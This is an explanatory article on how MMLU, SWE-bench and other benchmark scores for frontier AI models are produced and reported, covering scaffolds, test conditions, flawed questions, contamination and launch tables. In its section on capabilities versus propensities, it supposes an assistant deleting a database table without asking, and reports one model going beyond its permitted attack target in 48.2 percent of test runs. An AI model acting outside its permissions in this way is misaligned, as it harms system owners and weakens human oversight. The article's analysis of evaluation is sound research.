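# MMLU, SWE-bench and the reporting of frontier AI models

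## What is a benchmark, and where do its scores appear when a model is released?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable language models of their day, publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a new one. For years the two best-known entries in those tables were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software for the model to fix. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many of these tests itself, notes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that researchers and the public take much of their picture of AI progress from such scores. A reader can learn a fair amount from the scores about what a model can do, but little about how it behaves, for instance whether it admits that it doesn't know something.

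### Tasks, scoring rule and conditions

A benchmark result depends on the tasks, on the rule for scoring the answers, and on the conditions under which somebody ran the model. Take an invented exam question:

> A litre of water freezes solid. Its volume (A) shrinks by about 9 percent, (B) stays the same, (C) grows by about 9 percent, or (D) doubles.

The task is the text of the question. The scoring rule gives one point for C and nothing for any other letter, and the model's score on the whole exam is the share of questions it gets right. Random guessing would earn about 25 percent. The conditions are everything else, including the instruction before the question, whether the model may reason at length before it answers, and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is.

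Test conditions now matter fairly little for questions of this kind. Epoch AI looked at GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, and found that four public code libraries each used different instructions, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the instructions and temperature for a single model, the model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With only 198 questions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

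Now an invented bug. A small calendar library has a function that counts the days between two dates. A user complains that it returns 1 for 28 February to 1 March 2024, when the right answer is 2, because 2024 was a leap year. The model receives the complaint and the library's code, and has to change the code. Nobody reads the change to judge its quality. The scoring rule is a set of software tests, small programs that call the function and check the result, and the model does not see them. It gets credit only if the leap-year test now passes and the tests that passed before still pass. (SWE-bench works on this pattern, with real complaints.)

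Scores here can depend on more conditions, including whether the model can run the code or only read it, whether it can search the other files, how many attempts it gets, and how much computing power it has. Engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. They then repeated one benchmark of command-line tasks under six different allocations of resources.

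Everyone who downloads a benchmark gets the same tasks and scoring rule, but the test conditions often aren't included. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common language for writing benchmarks, defines a benchmark as *B* = (*P*, *S*, *D*), where *P* is a program that fixes what goes in and what comes out, *S* is a scoring function, and *D* is a dataset. The benchmark is complete without any AI system. A run, *R* = (*B*, AI), combines it with one particular system, and a published score is always the result of a run.

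### The scaffold

"One particular system" usually means more than a model. A language model takes in text and produces text. To fix the calendar bug, it needs software that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and determines when to stop. This software is called a scaffold, or in many papers a harness. Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds. A minimal scaffold might paste the complaint and a single file into a prompt and accept the first reply. The same model is more likely to fix the bug if the scaffold lets it run the function, see the wrong answer and try again.

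The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a scaffold that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent score and mentions the scaffold in a footnote, which says that these two settings better match real-world performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, had already made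 the case for them using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Matching real-world performance is a reasonable argument for using the higher score to estimate what a customer will get, but a weaker one for using it to judge which company has the better model.

Bug-fixing scores also vary with the scaffold, though less dramatically. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the thirty best entries on the whole leaderboard lay within 8.8 points of each other. These were not controlled experiments, and different teams submitted at different times. Three entries with nominally the same scaffold and model solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so part of the range probably reflects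 improvements to the same scaffold over time.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. Its best example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models, all run with the standard scaffold, differed by only 4.9 points.

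This doesn't hold everywhere. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks, includes a check on two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both scored 75.5 percent with a plain, general-purpose scaffold. With their own companies' products they scored slightly lower, at 73.6 and 69.8 percent, which is one and three fewer tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranges from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. The browsing figure is very uncertain (the plausible range reaches 0.58), but it seems safe to conclude that the scaffold's influence varies a lot between benchmarks. Since a reader can't tell in advance which case applies, it is sensible to treat every score on a multi-step task as the joint result of the model and its scaffold.

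### Launch tables, system cards and outside tests

When a company releases a model, its scores turn up in three places.

The launch table is the one most people see. The developer writes it as part of the announcement, for potential users and buyers. In a typical introduction, Anthropic writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that its table "compares the capabilities" of the new models with those of other leading ones. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has forty rows in nine groups, from computer use to abstract reasoning, with columns for the new model, its predecessor and four rivals. Many of the rivals' cells contain only a dash. OpenAI does include some rows in which a rival scores higher. On a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, for example, Astra scores 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7.

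The small print under such a table can show that neighbouring scores come from runs under different conditions. OpenAI's scores are the highest at any level of effort, so the model may have thought for much longer in one row than in another. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on a health benchmark. On a computer-aided design benchmark, the Claude scores come from a test modified in three ways, which Anthropic describes in its own documents.

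The developer that publishes the launch table also writes a system card, or model card, for researchers, officials, and customers who want to know about risks. It describes how the developer tested the model, what dangers it found and what safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, explains that these are one model in two configurations, and that the generally available one has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Cards are long, and the one for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

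Developers also revise system cards after publishing them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the discussion of limits in the section on alignment, or whether the model does what people intend. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

The model card was proposed in an academic paper in 2019, before today's general-purpose models, and has never had a binding format. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template does not require developers to link each capability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, and has no dedicated section for safety tests. Two developers can therefore each write a thorough card without giving readers results they can compare.

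Launch tables and system cards mostly report first-party evaluations, in which a developer tests its own model. Third-party results come from other organizations. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with the same documented settings for every model, and collects other results from official leaderboards and original sources. Governments also test models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, with a focus on national security and public safety.

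The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report". But when Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its own runs, most matched closely. These findings can both be true because test conditions can vary little on GPQA, which is multiple choice, but a great deal on a bug-fixing test.

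### From GLUE to SWE-bench

Neither MMLU nor SWE-bench appears among the forty rows of the GPT-6 Astra table. General benchmarks don't stay useful for long. GLUE, from 2018, combined nine tests of English comprehension, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and models passed its human baseline within about a year. MMLU followed in 2020 and tested knowledge instead. In 2021 OpenAI researchers released HumanEval, a set of 164 short, self-contained programming exercises. SWE-bench, from 2023, tested whether models could find and fix bugs in large bodies of real code. Benchmarks are usually replaced because of saturation, which means the top models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Scores are still rising quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last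 Exam, a newer test of expert knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that some researchers worry the field is running out of difficult tasks.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

GLUE, MMLU, HumanEval and SWE-bench are capability benchmarks. They score how well a model can do a task, and higher is better. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to its customer database and asks it to speed up a slow report. Being able to delete a table is a capability, but whether the assistant would delete one without asking because it was in the way is a matter of propensity, which an exam in database administration doesn't measure. The data and testing company Scale AI calls this the difference between "can-do" and "would-do".

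A model's capabilities and propensities can move in opposite directions. The GPT-6 Astra table, which reports OpenAI's own tests, includes a cybersecurity row showing that Astra can turn 42.4 percent of known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A row in the alignment group shows how often each model, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP.

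A safety property is any feature of a model's behaviour that bears on harm. Many are propensities, though not purely so. A model that rarely states falsehoods may know a lot, or may be good at recognising when it is unsure. The main kinds, several of which come from the framework in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, are these:

- factuality, including honesty about uncertainty
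- resistance to misuse, so that a user can't talk the model into helping with an attack
- staying within instructions and permissions
- fairness between groups of people
- protection of private information
- robustness, meaning that good behaviour survives unusual or hostile inputs
- respect for human agency, which rules out manipulating the user

Public benchmarks exist for qualities such as honesty and resistance to misuse, and the AI Index calls them responsible AI benchmarks. The first finding of its 2026 chapter is that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks like MMLU and SWE-bench, while "reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse". Developers do write at length about safety in their system cards.

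## What does an MMLU score measure?

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests how much academic and professional knowledge a model has learned from its training text. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. By then, large models' training text included all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but most existing tests covered reading, grammar or common sense that almost every child has. The team used multiple-choice questions because free-text answers are hard to grade.

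### From 57 subjects to one number

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the US medical licensing exam or the Graduate Record Examination, a test for entry to postgraduate study. Others come from university courses. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and include logical fallacies, human aging and moral scenarios. Every question has four options and one official answer.

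Hendrycks and colleagues give a typical question from conceptual physics. A ball dropped from rest accelerates downward at 9.8 m/s². If you throw it downward instead, is its acceleration just after it leaves your hand 9.8 m/s², more than that, less than that, or impossible to know without the speed of the throw? The answer is 9.8 m/s², because gravity is the only force on the ball once you let go.

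Five questions in each MMLU subject serve as worked examples, and another 1,540 across all subjects form a validation set for adjusting settings. The remaining 14,079 are the test, with at least 100 per subject. The version that later researchers downloaded has 14,042 test questions.

To test a model, the researcher writes a prompt that contains a line naming the subject, followed by the five worked examples with their answers, the new question and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. If A gets 41 percent, C gets 30 and the others get less, the model's answer is A. The model writes no reasoning and can't leave a question blank, so guessing carries no penalty. This is called five-shot prompting, and the same test without worked examples is called zero-shot.

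The final score is the share of all test questions that the model gets right, so subjects with more questions count for more. Professional law alone has 1,534 questions, or 11 percent of MMLU. Suppose a model scores 50 percent on professional law and 90 percent on abstract algebra, which has 100 questions. The plain average of the two scores is 70 percent, but the model got only 857 of the 1,634 questions right, or 52 percent.

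### The first scores, corrected for guessing

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9 percent with five examples and about 37.7 percent with none. Three smaller versions scored between 24.9 and 26.0 percent, no better than random guessing. GPT-3's scores also varied widely by subject. It scored 69 percent in US foreign policy and 26 percent in college chemistry, and it did better at college mathematics than at elementary mathematics.

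Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5 percent on MMLU. The researchers estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8 percent, which later became a well-known target for models, but no group of experts took the test. For subjects drawn from real exams with known results, the researchers used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87 percent for the medical licensing exam. For the other subjects, they made "an educated guess".

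All of these scores include some luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score *s* is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and therefore *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

Correcting for guessing gives GPT-3 a score of (0.439 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.252, so it answered roughly a quarter of the questions without guessing. The correction lowers the Mechanical Turk workers' score from 34.5 to 13 percent and the estimated expert score from 89.8 to 86 percent. It is crude, because someone who can rule out two options will guess right half the time. But it shows that guessing raises low scores much more than high ones.

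### Confidence, law and morality

Besides accuracy, the 2020 paper measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are correct. GPT-3 was poorly calibrated. Its average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points without worked examples, and by up to 14 points with them. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells have, it chose 23 with 97.5 percent confidence, although the correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs.

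The team also found accuracy close to chance on professional law and moral scenarios, and called this weakness "particularly concerning". They gave a smaller model, RoBERTa, further training on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, but this didn't help much, and the model still reached only 36.1 percent on the law questions.

At least one major developer's report later covered calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a calibration test on part of MMLU. The base model, trained only to predict text, was well calibrated, but its calibration was noticeably worse after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, an entry in an online collection of such measurements, calls this a rare case of a developer acknowledging the problem in a frontier model.

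A plausible explanation for the decline is that learning to predict text penalises misplaced confidence, while some kinds of post-training don't. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from preferences between pairs of answers.

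Outside researchers have also measured confidence on the full exam. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), GPT-3.5 answered 63 percent of the questions correctly. When one of its right answers was paired at random with one of its wrong answers, the model was more confident in the right one 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The figure for Google's PaLM 2 was 73 percent.

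Most readers of developers' reports saw none of this. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, gives a single overall MMLU figure for each model and prompting method in its main results table. The report covers honesty about uncertainty separately, using a set of unanswerable prompts. After post-training, Gemini Pro recognised that it couldn't answer in 69.3 percent of cases, compared with none for a version without training aimed at factuality. This result can't be compared with GPT-3's or GPT-4's calibration on MMLU.

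The law and morality results also became less visible. An early leaderboard in Hendrycks and colleagues' online repository combined the 57 subjects into four groups, putting law and moral scenarios under "humanities", and Google's table combined all the subjects. HELM, an independent leaderboard, still tracked law separately, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists its subject scores. The best of ten leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 75 percent on professional law, well above chance but far below its 93 percent on logical fallacies.

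### Flawed questions

Gema and colleagues mainly set out to check MMLU itself. Fourteen experts examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in total. They judged whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the official answer was that option. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source. The re-annotated set is called MMLU-Redux.

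They estimate that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions contain an error. Unclear questions account for 2.47 points of that, questions with several correct answers for 1.54, and wrong official answers for 1.42. The rest have unclear options or no correct option at all. The errors are concentrated in a few subjects:

| Subject | Questions in the test | Flawed, per 100 checked | Wrong official answer, per 100 checked |
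|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | 33 |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | 3 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | 21 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | 2 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 3 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 311 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the mistakes are copying errors. In college chemistry, the last line of a multi-line question could end up as option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. The law questions often assume US law without mentioning it.

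Only 43 of the 100 sampled virology questions were sound. Ten leading models scored between 55 and 60 percent on all the virology questions, and between 86 and 93 percent on the sound ones. The paper also stresses that rankings changed, with Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th place to a tie for first. The change in rankings is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a difference of three sound questions separates the first of the ten models from the last.

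The audit implies that even a model that knew everything would probably score between about 93.5 and 98.6 percent on the whole exam, because it would lose points on questions with wrong official answers and perhaps on some of the unclear ones. If two models score around 90 percent, a difference of one or two points between them could come from how each happens to respond to these questions.

### The order of the options and the wording of the prompt

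Someone who knows the answer to a question should still get it right when the answer moves from A to C. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues tested this on ten openly available models in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024). They shuffled the answers among the letters and counted a question as correct only if the model got both the original and the shuffled version right. Every model's score fell. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the strongest, went from 80.3 to 75.3 percent, and Falcon-40B-Instruct went from 54.7 to 39.8 percent.

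A score that requires two right answers can only stay the same or fall, though, and a model that guesses will rarely be right both times. The guessing formula gives the drop to expect from luck alone. If Llama-3-70B-Instruct knew 73.7 percent of the answers and guessed the rest, it would answer 73.7 + 26.3/16 = 75.4 percent of questions correctly both times, almost exactly what the researchers observed. For Falcon the same calculation gives 43.4 percent, so only about 3.6 points of its 14.9-point drop need another explanation. Sensitivity to order seems to be real in the weaker models, but the reported drops overstate it.

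*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found that GPT-4 was also sensitive to the order of the answer choices on a group of tests that included three MMLU subjects. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) changed how the answer choices were presented in three subjects. The score of the small model phi-2 fell by 11.3 points and that of Llama-2-7b rose by 0.3, so a change that looks neutral can help one model relative to another.

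The wording around the question also affects the score. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024, *MMLU-Pro*) ran models on MMLU with 24 different but reasonable prompts. Scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by almost 11 in the worst case.

### How Gemini Ultra passed 90 percent

In December 2023, which model ranked first on MMLU depended on how the test was run. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, announced that Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0 percent and was "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". They attributed the score to a "new benchmark approach" that let the model think more carefully about difficult questions.

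Google's technical report explains the approach. The model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the 32 attempts agree, their answer counts. If they don't, the model falls back on the single answer it finds most likely without any reasoning. Google chose the level of agreement required using the validation questions. The report also gives results for the ordinary five-shot test, and for GPT-4 under both methods:

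| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, with fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Gemini Ultra scores higher than GPT-4 under the new method and lower under the old one. On its product page, Google compared Gemini's 90.0 percent under the new method with GPT-4's 86.4 percent under the old one, and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. The new method is a legitimate way to use a model, and Google did publish all four scores. But the product page left out each model's score under the other method, so its readers had no reason to suspect that the order could reverse.

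Gemini Ultra's lead over human experts was even smaller. It scored 0.24 points, or about 34 questions, above the experts' estimated 89.8 percent. The standard error of a 90 percent score on a test of this length is about 0.25 points, and the human figure was partly a guess.

### Has the model seen the questions before?

MMLU's questions came from the public internet, where developers also get much of their training text. Researchers call it contamination when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model's score may then reflect memory of the test instead of knowledge of the subject.

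Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised test questions. If it had memorised a question, it should assign a high probability to the exact wording and also answer correctly. Instead, subjects with more predictable wording tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.43 in the zero-shot test. They also noted that many of their sources kept questions and answers on separate pages. The check used averages for whole subjects, so it could easily have missed a few hundred memorised questions, and it covered only models from 2020.

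*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found an MMLU question and its answer, almost word for word, in the training data of Meta's Llama models. Another question appeared without the options or the answer, which probably helps a model less.

It's much harder to tell how many points contamination adds. *MMLU-CF* (2024) built a replacement exam with 10,000 test questions, rewritten so that models couldn't rely on memory. A model that scored 88.0 percent on the original scored well below that on the replacement. The paper attributes the drop to both the difficulty of the new exam and the lack of leaked questions, so the gap doesn't show how much contamination alone contributes.

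Gema and colleagues also found that, in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, which they interpret as possible memorisation of wrong answers. In both subjects, however, most of the flawed questions had several correct options, so a model could match the official answer without having seen it.

Google's results on another test, HellaSwag, best illustrate how much leaked questions could raise a score. Gemini Ultra scored 87.8 percent on this multiple-choice benchmark of common sense, then 96.0 percent after a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to HellaSwag's own training questions. The two runs used different numbers of worked examples, but such a large increase after so little training suggests that even slight exposure can matter. Google's report includes no comparable experiment for MMLU, so it remains unknown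 how much leaked questions raise MMLU scores.

### MMLU-Pro and MMMLU

By mid-2024 most leading models scored between 86 and 87 percent on MMLU, so the test could barely separate them. Wang and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro to separate them better. They first gave the original questions to eight small models and removed the 5,886 that more than four of them got right. They then added harder questions from science, engineering and other fields, and many of these questions require several steps of calculation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring most questions from four choices to ten. Experts checked the answers, and another model flagged options marked wrong that might be right. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 broad subjects.

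The reviewers' findings also provide a second check on the original exam. Among the 8,051 MMLU questions that passed the first filter, they found 350 wrong official answers and 385 otherwise unusable questions, about 9 percent in total. That is reasonably consistent with the 6.49 percent from MMLU-Redux, since small models tend to "fail" questions whose official answers are wrong, and the filter would have kept most of those. Gema and colleagues report that some of the old errors remain in MMLU-Pro.

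MMLU-Pro spread the models out more than MMLU did. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, at 72.6 and 63.7 percent. Changing the prompt moved MMLU-Pro scores by only about 2 points. Letting GPT-4o write out its reasoning raised its score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 1.5 on MMLU, so the new questions depend much more on reasoning.

Fewer lucky guesses explain very little of the lower scores on MMLU-Pro. When GPT-4o reasoned on both tests, it scored 88.7 percent on MMLU and 72.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, a fall of 16.1 points. After correcting both scores for guessing, assuming every MMLU-Pro question has ten options, the fall is still 15.4 points.

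OpenAI released MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, in 2024. Professional translators put the test questions into 14 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, so that testers can see whether a model loses knowledge outside English. MMMLU keeps the official answers, including the mistaken ones, and the American slant of the original, so a model tested in Swahili still has to answer questions about US law.

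Both tests soon became easy for the best models, which scored about 90 percent on each by the end of 2025 and so have little room to improve in 2026. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) used MMLU-Pro for an experiment that required multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty, and made the questions harder by adding further plausible wrong options.

### What a high score is evidence of

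A model that scores 90 percent on MMLU knows a great deal. Guessing could account for only about 3 of those points, and nothing in the audits suggests that most of the rest is spurious. The score is poor evidence that the model knows more than one that scores 88 percent, particularly if different companies ran the two tests. It also shows only that the model can pick a good answer from a list, and people rarely give a chatbot four answers to choose from. Wang and colleagues concede that even their harder version of the test may miss what open-ended answers would reveal.

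MMLU's moral scenarios test a capability, which is predicting common moral judgements about written situations. A model could get every one of them right without any tendency to act on those judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that high performance on the scenarios, and on law, would be crucial for aligning future systems with human values. They have a point, because a model that can't tell which actions people condemn will have trouble avoiding them.

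## What does a SWE-bench score measure?

A SWE-bench score is the share of real software problems for which a model wrote a change that passed hidden tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed SWE-bench to be closer to a programmer's job than HumanEval's short exercises, because the hard part of that job is often finding the few wrong lines among thousands of files.

### From pull requests to tasks

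The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers host and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes a report called an "issue". Somebody writes a fix and submits it as a "pull request". The project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the code. A careful programmer includes tests with the fix to show that it works.

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests and kept only those with at least one test that failed before the human fix and passed after it. They also dropped candidates that wouldn't install or run, and those whose tests called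 a function that the fix itself had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

This method needs very little human labour, because users wrote the questions and programmers wrote the grading tests years earlier. The grading is therefore only as good as the tests those programmers happened to write.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the project's code as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The original human fix, called the gold patch, typically changes about 15 lines inside a single function.

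Two sets of hidden tests then grade the patch. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem in the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the model gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

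### One task from issue to grade

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. One of its issues concerns QDP, a text format for tables of data. A QDP file can contain a command such as "READ SERR 1 2", which identifies the columns that come with measurement errors. The original QDP software ignores capitalisation, but Astropy crashed on "read serr 1 2". The user who reported this asked that Astropy stop requiring capitals, and included a two-line file that should load.

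Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model in 2023, received the issue and the file that needed changing. It found the search pattern that contained "READ" and "ERR" and rewrote it in lower case. The new pattern matched "read serr 1 2" but no longer matched "READ SERR 1 2", so files that used to load would now cause problems. The human programmer had made the whole pattern ignore case and made Astropy accept a lower-case "no" as the mark for a missing value.

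To grade Claude 2's patch, the benchmark's software installed the old version of Astropy, added the tests from the human pull request, applied the patch and ran one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. The patch failed the new test and some of the existing ones, so it scored zero.

Most attempts failed in 2023. The models couldn't run code or look around the project. A keyword search picked some files to put in the prompt, and the model wrote one patch. Claude 2 solved the most tasks, 1.96 percent, or about 45. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17 percent. Some of the failures were due to the search, which at one common prompt length missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. But even when the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved only 4.8 percent.

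### How SWE-bench became SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tracks how well its models can act on their own as a risk, and it used SWE-bench as one measure of this. It came to suspect that faulty tasks were making models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a scikit-learn issue in which a user noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" To pass the hidden test, a model had to make the function display a warning with exact wording that included the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24. The maintainers had settled on that wording in a discussion the model couldn't see.

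Working with the SWE-bench team, OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. They rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how unclear the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one reviewer removed the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3 percent of tasks for unclear issues and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. Including tasks with other problems, OpenAI removed 68.3 percent. It concedes that such a strict rule probably removed some good tasks. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the most time-consuming ones as possible and drawing the rest at random.

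GPT-4o's best score was 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that increase comes from easier tasks. Developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8 percent of the original tasks and for more than 90 percent of the Verified tasks. But scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so removing the unfair tasks must account for part of the gain.

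The review was designed to find tests that were too strict. Reviewers could note in a comment that a test was too easy to pass, but none of the standard questions covered this.

### What the 500 tasks are like

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, analysed the benchmark's 500 tasks for Epoch AI. Nearly half come from Django. The five projects with the most tasks supply over 80 percent of the total, and the five with the fewest supply about 8 percent. Since the score is the percentage of all tasks solved, a model that is unusually good at Django can score well even if it is mediocre on other projects.

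Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some are twelve years old. About 87 percent are bug reports, 9 percent are requests for features, and the rest ask for code to be reorganised. Most of the fixes are small:

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
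| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The time estimates may be too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, had engineers fix six of the issues. The four issues labelled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But six issues is a tiny sample, and the estimates are for someone who already knows the code, and these engineers may not have known it.

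Brand and Denain also looked for tasks that were still faulty after the review. They manually checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole benchmark is flawed. OpenAI later audited the hardest tasks and announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped using the benchmark.

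Some issues include a suggested fix, which other researchers have called a leak. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often contain one. They seem right, but the suggested fixes are another reason to read the score narrowly. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects. It is much weaker evidence that the model can design a new system or work in a company's private code, which it has never seen.

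### How the conditions change the score

Brand and Denain conclude that the scaffold influences a SWE-bench Verified score as much as the model's ability does. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, with an early scaffold that only retrieved files, and 28.3 percent with a later one called CodeR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3 to 70.2 percent with a custom scaffold.

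An outside tester can also get a far lower score than the developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported 57.6 percent for one version of its R1 model, while Epoch AI got 33 percent with its own setup. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to use the tools in Epoch's scaffold correctly, which ended the attempt. A model can therefore score low because it doesn't suit the scaffold rather than because it can't fix bugs.

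A SWE-bench score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, from a company that sells a coding agent, reports 76.1 percent on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. For the second figure, a task counts as solved if any of the three patches passes the hidden tests. A customer has no hidden tests and would have to work out which patch to use. Some scaffolds generate several patches and choose one to submit. This is a fair way to use a model, but it costs more per task.

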